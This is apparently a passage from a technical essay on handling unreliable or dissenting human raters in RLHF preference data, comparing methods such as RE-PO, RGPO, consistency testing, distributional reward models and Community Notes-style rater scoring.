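This limit is the best argument for keeping rater identities. When the reward difference is 1, a rater who never flips picks the better response 73% of the time, and one who flips a fifth of their labels picks it 64% of the time. After 184 labels each, the average per rater in MultiPref, the gap between the two raters' scores would be about 1.9 times its standard error. The developer still couldn't tell which labels were flipped, but would have fair evidence of who flips more often and could give all of that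 person's labels less weight.

### Weights learned from a validation set

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, choose weights according to how well the resulting reward model does on trusted validation data. Each label starts with the weight

$$w^0 = \exp(u - \gamma q)$$

Here $u$ measures how much the reward model's score changes when random parts of the model are switched off, $q$ measures how far its average score is from the label, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. A label starts with a high weight if the model's score varies a lot, and with a low weight if the score is stable but far from the label. Training then alternates between fitting the reward model to the weighted data and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on 3,500 validation examples.

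Accuracy on RewardBench was 85.3% with ordinary training, 86.4% with the starting weights alone, 89.1% with learned weights alone and 90.2% with both. Ordinary training got the validation examples as extra training data, so the comparison was fair to it.

To save computation, however, DORM weighted each of five datasets rather than each label. During training, HelpSteer2's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while the weight of OffsetBias, a dataset meant to reduce the biases of AI judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. A developer could learn a weight for each rater in the same way. But learning 227 weights from 3,500 examples would be much less precise than learning five, and the people who labeled the validation set would decide which raters gained influence.

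*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a small network to set the weights without clean validation data, using signals such as the model's own reward difference. The network gave flipped and unflipped labels clearly different weights when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped, but separating them became much harder at extreme flip rates.

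### RE-PO

RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, does use rater identities. It gives each label a soft version that depends on both the rater's record and the language model's opinion. Every rater $k$ starts with a reliability $\eta_k$ of 0.9, and training repeats four steps for each batch of labels:

1. Calculate $p$, the probability that the language model currently gives to the recorded choice. In DPO, this is $\sigma(\Delta)$.
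2. Combine it with the rater's reliability to get the probability that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

3. Update the language model, with $w$ as the soft label.
4. Move the rater's reliability a tenth of the way toward the average $w$ of their labels in the batch.

These are the two steps of EM, except that RE-PO uses the language model's predictions in place of other raters' labels, so it can score a rater whose comparisons nobody else labeled.

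Suppose the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 0.2. If the rater's reliability is 0.7, the weight is $0.14/(0.14 + 0.24) = 0.37$. If the reliability is 0.95, the weight is $0.19/(0.19 + 0.04) = 0.83$. Both labels pull the model toward the recorded choice, because both weights are above 0.2. The pull is the difference, which is 0.17 for the first rater and 0.63 for the second, compared with 0.8 in ordinary DPO. Cao and colleagues write that a very low weight reverses the direction of training, but in the DPO version this happens only if the rater's reliability is below 0.5.

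Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training data | Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
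| UltraFeedback | DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| UltraFeedback | rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| UltraFeedback | DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | DPO | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| MultiPref | DPO with RE-PO | 31.8% | 41.1% |

rDPO did worse than plain DPO here, although it did better in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate, which nobody knows for the original UltraFeedback labels.

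RE-PO also improved results with three other training losses on both models, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. Label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of those six cases.

The largest gain in the table, 7.0 points for Mistral on UltraFeedback, is not evidence for or against scoring raters, because that data has no rater identities. With a single virtual rater, each label has exactly the same pull in RE-PO as in UDPO. The last column of the earlier table of pulls shows this pull for a reliability of 0.8. The only difference is that RE-PO estimates the flip rate during training, while a developer using UDPO has to choose it.

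Only the MultiPref runs, with 227 raters, test rater scoring. The gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama; with a second AI judge, they were 2.7 and 4.1. These gains are encouraging, but they are measured against plain DPO, not against a version of RE-PO that ignores who gave each label. That version gained 7.0 and 3.3 points on UltraFeedback. The datasets differ, so we can't compare the gains directly, and the results don't show that using rater identities helped.

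### How stable are RE-PO's gains?

RE-PO's results depend heavily on two settings. Cao and colleagues varied each of them for Mistral on UltraFeedback, where plain DPO scored 28.5%.

| Starting reliability | Win rate | Update rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 31.4% | 0.001 | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 0.01 | 30.1% |
| **0.9** | **35.5%** | **0.1** | **35.5%** |
| 0.99 | 30.9% | 0.5 | 33.4% |
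| | | 1.0 | 31.1% |

Every setting beat DPO, but usually by 2 or 3 points rather than 7. Starting reliabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 scored almost the same, and it's hard to see why 0.9 alone should do so much better. Cao and colleagues suggest that 0.9 strikes the right balance between trusting and doubting the labels. The higher score could also be partly or wholly luck. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each prompt counts as a win or a loss, and variation between training runs would add to that. The main experiments used the highest-scoring settings. If Cao and colleagues chose them by these scores, the 7.0 points would overstate the gain a developer should expect.

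Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO's reliability estimates separately by making copies of a dataset, flipping more and more of the labels in one copy, and treating each copy as a rater. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, as measured with labels from GPT-4o. Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities are already correct.

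That condition shows that the method is partly circular. The raters' labels are supposed to teach the model what people prefer, but the model's current preferences determine how much each rater's labels influence it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to every choice one rater makes, and this probability stays fixed during training. With the default settings, the rater's reliability would fall from 0.9 to below 0.5 after 14 batches containing their labels. From then on, training would push the model away from the rater's choices.

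Real raters would agree with the model on many comparisons, so few of their scores would fall that far. In MultiPref, most estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of lower scores that remained when Cao and colleagues changed the starting value. They say the method could fail if the starting model's preferences were badly wrong, but report no sign of this in their experiments. Random flips are the easiest case, however, because the model can learn the right answer from the unflipped labels. The test with copied datasets didn't include a rater whose preferences were consistently different.

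### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) scores raters before training starts, so the language model does not affect the scores. Its method, RGPO, combines relabeling with a multiplied loss.

The relabeling uses the Dawid-Skene model, with a tie as a third possible answer. RGPO keeps the most probable answer for each comparison and discards the comparison if that answer is a tie. It then measures how strongly the raters agreed. Among those who chose a side, let $P$ be the share of the total reliability that belongs to raters who chose left. The consistency $s$ is one minus the entropy of the vote, and the weight $\tilde{s}$ is a compressed version of it:

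$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right]$$

If five equally reliable raters split three to two, $P$ is 0.6, the consistency is 0.03 and, with the default $\lambda$ of 1, the weight is 0.51. If all five agree, the consistency is 1 and the weight is 0.88. A unanimous comparison therefore counts only 1.7 times as much as one that nearly tied.

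Reliability affects this weight only when raters disagree. If all raters who chose a side agree, $P$ is 0 or 1 regardless of their scores, so two poor raters who agree get the same weight, 0.88, as two excellent ones. The scores have more effect on the relabeling.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.55% to 38.30%. Adding or removing each part separately shows where the gain came from. (Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, also with an AI judge.)

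| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with an unweighted vote | 35.55% | 39.51% | 43.70% |
| Weighted loss only | 35.77% | 38.97% | 42.50% |
| Relabeling only | 37.48% | 40.13% | 45.40% |
| Both | 38.30% | 40.74% | 46.60% |

The weighted loss alone barely changed the first measure and slightly lowered the other two. Relabeling alone produced about 70% of the gain on the first measure. Adding the weights to relabeling seemed to help further, but the differences are around one point, and the paper used only one random seed.

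Stronger weighting did worse. When the researchers used the consistency itself as the weight, a three-to-two vote counted for only 0.03, and the win rate was 35.54%, lower than for relabeling without weights. They attribute this to the smaller weights weakening the training signal. The model may also have lost useful information from close votes.

The results for different values of $\lambda$ suggest how much the win rate varies by chance. A larger $\lambda$ makes the weights more equal. At $\lambda$ values of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the win rates were 36.07%, 38.30%, 37.65%, 36.88%, 36.40% and 39.08%. The most equal weights gave the highest win rate, but there was no steady trend. If $\lambda$ had no real effect, these figures would imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points between training runs.

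### What relabeling removed

Relabeling also changed the amount of training data. Under an unweighted vote, 12% of MultiPref's comparisons were ties, compared with 29% under RGPO. Since both versions discard ties, RGPO trained on about 7,400 comparisons and plain DPO on about 9,200. RGPO's training time was 19% shorter, as we would expect with 19% fewer comparisons, though the paper presents this as a gain in efficiency.

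The benefit could therefore come from knowing which raters to believe, or just from discarding close comparisons. The researchers tried to rule out the second explanation by removing labels that raters had marked as unsure or guesses, which raised the length-corrected win rate only to 36.08%. But this step removed just 4% of the individual labels, so it doesn't show the effect of discarding as many comparisons as RGPO did.

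HelpSteer2 provides some indirect evidence. Its public data doesn't identify raters, so the researchers treated all the labels in first position in the list as one rater, all those in second position as another, and so on, for six "raters" in total. About 1,000 people produced these labels, so each "rater" probably combines labels from many people. The estimated reliabilities still ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and the six groups had different scoring patterns, which suggests that the order of the labels isn't random.

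RGPO raised the DPO win rate on this data by 3.0 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though scores for mixed groups of raters can't identify an individual careless rater. On MultiPref, which has real rater identities, the gains were 2.8 and 1.1 points. Most of RGPO's benefit may therefore not depend on knowing who the raters are.

Across two datasets, two models, three training losses and three measures, RGPO scored higher than the unweighted version in 32 of 36 comparisons. It scored lower in the other four, all with Qwen. On MultiPref, its Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO, a related loss. On HelpSteer2, its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by about half a point with both DPO and IPO.

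The biggest improvements came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. For Llama on HelpSteer2, RGPO raised the raw win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%. The model scored 31.6% before any of this training, so RGPO reversed only part of the decline.

### A test of rater identity

RE-PO and RGPO both improved on plain DPO in most tests, which is reasonable evidence that handling unreliable labels in some way helps. But neither paper shows that the improvement came from scoring individual raters.

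A developer could test this by training RE-PO on MultiPref three times. One version would use the real rater identities, another would treat everyone as a single rater, and the third would shuffle the identities at random among the labels. Shuffling keeps the number of raters and the number of labels per rater the same, so if the version with real identities did better than the shuffled one, the advantage would have to come from knowing who gave each label. RGPO needs the same test, but every version should also train on the same number of comparisons so that discarding close comparisons can't explain the result.

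If scores vary between runs by 1.2 points, as the $\lambda$ experiment suggests, each version would need about 12 runs for a one-point advantage to exceed two standard errors. This is practical for small models. The runs on MultiPref took less than 70 minutes per pass through the data on three GPUs.

AI judges produced all the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores, and they may prefer the same kinds of answers as the language models being trained. RE-PO gives less weight to raters who disagree with the model, so it could raise these scores by moving the model away from what people want. Testing the model on held-out human comparisons would help to detect this, especially if the developer reported the results separately for raters with high and low scores.

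It's also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. RE-PO and RGPO were tested mainly on models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the RGPO experiments trained only a small set of added parameters. A larger model might be less affected by random labeling mistakes, even without weighting the labels. It could also memorize the labels more easily, and then RE-PO would score every rater as reliable.

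## Can a score tell a careless rater from one with a minority view?

A score based on agreement with other raters can't tell a careless rater from one with a minority view. Suppose 60 raters prefer long answers, 40 prefer short ones, and each rater chooses the wrong answer by their own standard 10% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model assumes each comparison has one true answer, so it has to treat consistent disagreement as error. If it starts from the majority vote, it will treat the longer answer as correct and estimate an accuracy of 90% for the raters who prefer long answers and 10% for those who prefer short ones. If the developer had instead hired 40 people who prefer long answers and 60 who prefer short ones, the scores would swap, even though the raters would be just as careful.

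R4, who disagreed with the majority on seven of eight comparisons, may be in the same position as the forty. To find out whether R4 is careless, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the other raters' choices.

### Asking the same person again

The simplest evidence is how R4 answers the same question on another day. The table shows what different kinds of rater would do, assuming gold items in which one response is plainly broken or false and both responses are about equally long.

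| Rater | Same comparison, days later | Same comparison, responses swapped | Gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Repeats half of the choices | Repeats half of the choices | Half right |
| Always clicks left, like R3 | Repeats every choice | Reverses every choice | Half right |
| Marks the worse response by mistake | Repeats most choices | Repeats most choices | Nearly all wrong |
| Prefers short answers | Repeats most choices | Repeats most choices | Nearly all right |

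Giving raters the same items again separates those who guess from those who consistently disagree with the majority. But a rater who misread the instructions is as consistent as one with unusual taste, so the developer also needs the gold items or a conversation with the rater to tell them apart.

These tests need many repeats. With 20 repeated comparisons, a rater who guesses has a 6% chance of repeating at least 14 choices. A rater who repeats 68% of their choices in the long run, like the participants in the memory study, has only a 53% chance of doing so. A pass mark of 14 would therefore reject nearly half of the people who have real but wavering preferences.

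### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Their starting point is survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They sort responses into four kinds:

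| Kind | Example: a model's reply in PRISM | Scores from the same rater | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or down-weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
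| Measurement artifact: the task went wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference, sometimes not fully settled | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections aren't good people | 63, 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people | 1 |

The last column counts 44 cases in which a rater scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers sorted these cases by hand and classed all 18 that involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They take this as support for the categories, but the support is weak because they also considered the type of content when choosing a category.

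Their proposed rater weights rest on four consistency tests. Besides repeating an item later or swapping the responses, a developer can reword the item or ask about different items that involve the same value. A weighted average of the results, or simply the lowest one, becomes the rater's reliability, which multiplies the loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ on that rater's labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \text{Reliability}_j \, \mathcal{L}_j$$

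If reliability is the share of choices a rater repeats, someone who guesses still gets a weight of 0.5. Doubling the share and subtracting one would fix this. A guesser would then get zero, and someone who repeats 68% of choices would get 0.36.

Testing raters with repeated items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. An average MultiPref rater, with 184 labels, would have only about 15 even at 8%.

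### How inconsistent were the raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of scores in PRISM, where each pair came from one person rating similar material. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 pairs (19.9%). But only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one response better.

In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers studied seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three pairs equivalent, but raters' scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, but raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

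The most extreme case involved two requests for instructions to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One rater gave 100 to the version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" and 0 to the version about suppressing automatic shutdowns. Raters as a group also scored the alarm version higher, by about 15 points. Either the wording influenced many raters in the same direction, or they didn't think the two requests were equivalent.

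### What filtering changed

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. This part of the analysis used neither repeated nor reworded questions. It measured how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{j,t} = \frac{\text{variance of rater } j\text{'s scores on theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of } j\text{'s scores}}$$

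A ratio near 0 means the rater gives similar scores to everything on a theme. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A rater can also get a high ratio by judging each request closely. Suppose two raters, Nina and Paul, each score five prompts about weapons and five about money. Nina gives every weapons prompt 90 and every money prompt 10, so her ratio is 0. Paul reads each request closely and gives the five prompts in each theme scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, so his ratio is slightly above 1. Paul counts as inconsistent, but he may have judged the requests more carefully than Nina did.

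The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

To test the majority judgments, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to combine both changes, 28 prompts in total. Filtering out the inconsistent half would then change 17 of the majority judgments, or about 11%.

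The results show that filtering out inconsistent raters changes whose views count, but not that it corrects the data. Consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful on average, so removing the others makes the data stricter. The analysis doesn't establish that the stricter judgments are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group, but it would still remove many people who judge harm more leniently.

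To show that filtering corrects errors, researchers could ask people to rate the same prompts twice and compare the judgments that remain after filtering with those of experts who know how dangerous each request is.

A rater who passes every repetition test may still understand the criteria differently from other raters. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third offering steps to follow. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria and running a statistical check for questions that work differently in different groups. If the interviews reveal a misunderstanding, clearer instructions are a better remedy than weighting the raters' labels.

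### What one reward model does with mixed tastes

A developer could decide to leave every steady rater at full weight. The reward model will still combine their tastes in a particular way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that an ordinary reward model trained on a mixed group ranks responses like a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others:

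$$B(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

This follows from the Bradley-Terry loss when people compare every pair equally often and the reward model is free to give each response any score. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response $a$, and a response with a higher reward always has more predicted wins. The right side is the Borda count, so ranking responses by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

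The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so its Borda count is 1.2. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 1.4. The reward model therefore puts B first and predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. Without C in the data, A would come first.

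Rater weights can reverse this outcome. If an agreement score halves each minority rater's weight, the majority's share of the total weight rises from 60% to 75%. A's count is then 1.5 and B's is 1.25, so A wins. That isn't obviously an improvement, since A is the last choice of 40% of raters and B is nobody's last choice.

### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In the example, A would have a wide distribution and B a narrow one, and a developer could see that people disagree about A. One version predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

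$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which plays the same part as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model.

Choices between two responses can't fully determine these means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and add two rough labels for each response, called anchors. One records whether the response clears a low bar, and the other whether it clears a high one.

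Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a response clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 31%, its mean is still 0 but its standard deviation is 2. People rate both responses the same on average, but disagree more about the second.

In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 judges, not from people. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, labels from the smaller judge raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 73.2% without anchors. Accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, was 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Results on PPE-P were better with the larger HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM datasets. The ordinary models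 did not use the AI judges' labels, so some of the gain probably comes from this extra information rather than from modeling disagreement.

A developer can use the standard deviation to avoid responses that some people would strongly dislike, by choosing the response with the best low estimate, such as $r - 1.28s$, instead of the best average. When Fang and colleagues picked responses this way, a separate reward model scored the picks higher. But the model may also avoid answers that a minority loves and others don't, such as the very short ones R4 may prefer.

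### Margins, groups and individuals

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, adjust the training loss for each comparison. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge every comparison ten times and turned the split into a margin $m$, which is 1 for a unanimous result, 0.8 for nine to one and 0 for five to five. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

When the two rewards are equal, a label has a pull of 0.73 if the comparison is unanimous and the usual 0.5 if it is evenly split. The reward model therefore learns larger differences where people would probably agree. This method keeps contested comparisons in the data, whereas RGPO discards ties.

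Three people estimated how many users out of ten would prefer each response in 150 test pairs. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, such as which season is best, the margin raised the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 prompts with one correct answer, the correlation hardly changed (0.802 and 0.799). The sample is small, and ten answers from one language model may not reproduce disagreement between people.

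The question put to the three people could also help with R4. If R4 chooses the short response and says that only two people in ten would agree, R4 probably knows the preference is unusual. A rater who marks the wrong response by mistake would be more likely to expect others to agree.

The most direct alternative is to give groups or individuals their own reward models, using background information or a person's earlier choices. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods that Fang and colleagues list, trains the language model for whichever group would otherwise be worst off. If two of 20 raters with 500 labels each share R4's taste, their group has 1,000 labels to learn from. A single person usually has far fewer, so it makes sense to start from a shared reward and add a personal adjustment:

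$$r_j(x, y) = r(x, y) + f_j \, g(x, y)$$

Here $g$ describes a feature on which people differ, such as length, and $f_j$ measures how much rater $j$ likes it. If rater $j$ has no stable preferences, $f_j$ will mostly reflect noise.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, already works similarly. Contributors write notes adding context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, described an early version in *Birdwatch* (2022).

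Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the central formula. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the model predicts it as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u\, g_n$$

- $\mu$ is the baseline for all ratings.
- $h_u$ is rater $u$'s general tendency to call notes helpful.
- $i_n$ is the quality of note $n$, after the other terms have accounted for their share of the rating.
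- $f_u\, g_n$ is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's.

The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings alone, with a penalty that keeps the numbers small. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues studied, a note became public if $i_n$ was at least 0.4.

For example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and $\mu + h_u$ is 0.3 for everyone. All 80 call one note helpful and all 20 call it unhelpful. If we ignore the penalty, the fit gives the note a quality of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5, so it stays hidden despite an average rating of 0.8. Three quarters of each group call another note helpful. Its average is 0.75, but its quality is 0.45, so X publishes it.

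So far, the method treats steady dissent as a viewpoint and not as an error. But after this first round, it also scores the raters. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of the program's own documentation, defines the rater helpfulness score as

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of valid ratings, $s$ is how many of them matched the note's final status, and $h$ is the number of notes the rater called helpful that others overwhelmingly marked as abusive. A rating is valid only if the rater gave it before the result was known and, at most, 48 hours after the note appeared. Raters who score below 0.66 don't count in the second round of note scoring.

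With 20 valid ratings and no penalties, a rater needs at least 14 matches to stay in. R4, who matched the majority once in eight, would score 0.125 if the final results followed the majority. R4's answers could be explained in the first round as a different viewpoint, and R4 would then be removed for holding it because of the low score.

### Did scoring make raters conform?

In September 2022, Community Notes introduced a related score called Rating Impact, which tied permission to write notes to agreement with final results. The program publishes its code and ratings, so Alimohammadi and colleagues could estimate raters' viewpoints before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint match and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial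 notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

This fits the theory that people hide their dissent when it would lower their score, but doesn't prove it. The new rule applied to every contributor, so there was no comparison group. The program also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. In October 2022, notes became visible to all US users and Twitter changed owners.

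Alimohammadi and colleagues propose scoring raters by how predictable they are once the model knows their viewpoint. They average the squared prediction errors for each rater and use the inverse as the weight:

$$w_u = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_u^2}, \qquad \hat\sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{|N(u)|} \sum_{n \in N(u)} (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2$$

$N(u)$ is the set of notes that the rater scored. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps a high weight, as long as the disagreement fits their estimated viewpoint. These weights reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%. The test measured whether the method predicts ratings, not whether it selects more accurate notes.

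Weighting raters by predictability can also favor people who don't read the notes. If someone calls every note helpful, the term $h_u$ accounts for the habit, and the remaining error comes mainly from differences in note quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, this rater's mean squared error is about 0.04. The average error after the rule change was 0.106, so this person would get more than twice the weight of a rater with average error.

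Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) suggest giving each rater a separate sensitivity to note quality, much like $\beta_j$ in the extended Bradley-Terry model. A rater who calls every note helpful should then have a sensitivity near zero. In simulations by Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), the existing algorithm also suppressed a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes and was highly sensitive to rater bias.

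### What carries over to preference data

The formula adapts well to choices between two responses. A model could predict that rater $j$ chooses the left response with probability

$$\sigma\big(h_j + [r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}] + f_j\,[g_{\text{left}} - g_{\text{right}}]\big)$$

Here $h_j$ would capture R3's habit of clicking left, and $f_j$ could capture R4's possible taste for short answers. The rule about valid ratings also applies, since a developer can score only labels that raters gave before seeing anyone else's.

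The terms are harder to estimate for preference data. Community Notes fits a quality and a viewpoint for each note separately, which takes many ratings per note. Preference datasets have too few labels per comparison for that, so the reward model would have to predict both from the text. A single number may also be too little to describe a viewpoint, because people may divide differently over length than over safety.

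Community Notes can also leave a post without a note if the two sides don't agree. A language model has to respond to a question about a divisive politician, even if only to decline, and there may be no response that both sides like.

### One standard or several?

On some questions, a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority is wrong, as when someone keeps preferring "London" as the capital of France. The same is true when the instructions set a rule. If they forbid responses that reveal private addresses, a rater who keeps choosing such responses isn't applying the rule. That rater may have a good argument for changing it, but that should be settled outside the labeling.

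On matters of taste, the majority is no more correct than the minority. Down-weighting raters who prefer short answers only makes the model worse for users who share that preference, so it's better to model the difference or let users choose.

Contested values are harder to handle, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has to follow some standard. One argument for a written rule is that people can see who set it and object to it. An agreement score also sets a standard, but the decision is hidden in the label weights. Giving different groups different answers avoids imposing one view, but it becomes risky when a disagreement about values also involves facts, because some users would then get false information that suits them.

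Many comparisons involve both fact and taste. If R4 chooses a short response that contains a false claim, the label doesn't show whether R4 missed the error or cared more about brevity. A developer could ask raters which response is more accurate and then which they prefer, much as *Safe RLHF* separated helpfulness from safety. R4's answers about accuracy could then determine R4's weight on factual questions. They would also give some evidence of whether R4 reads carefully, which matters for questions of taste too. But a careful reader can still lack the knowledge to spot a false claim.
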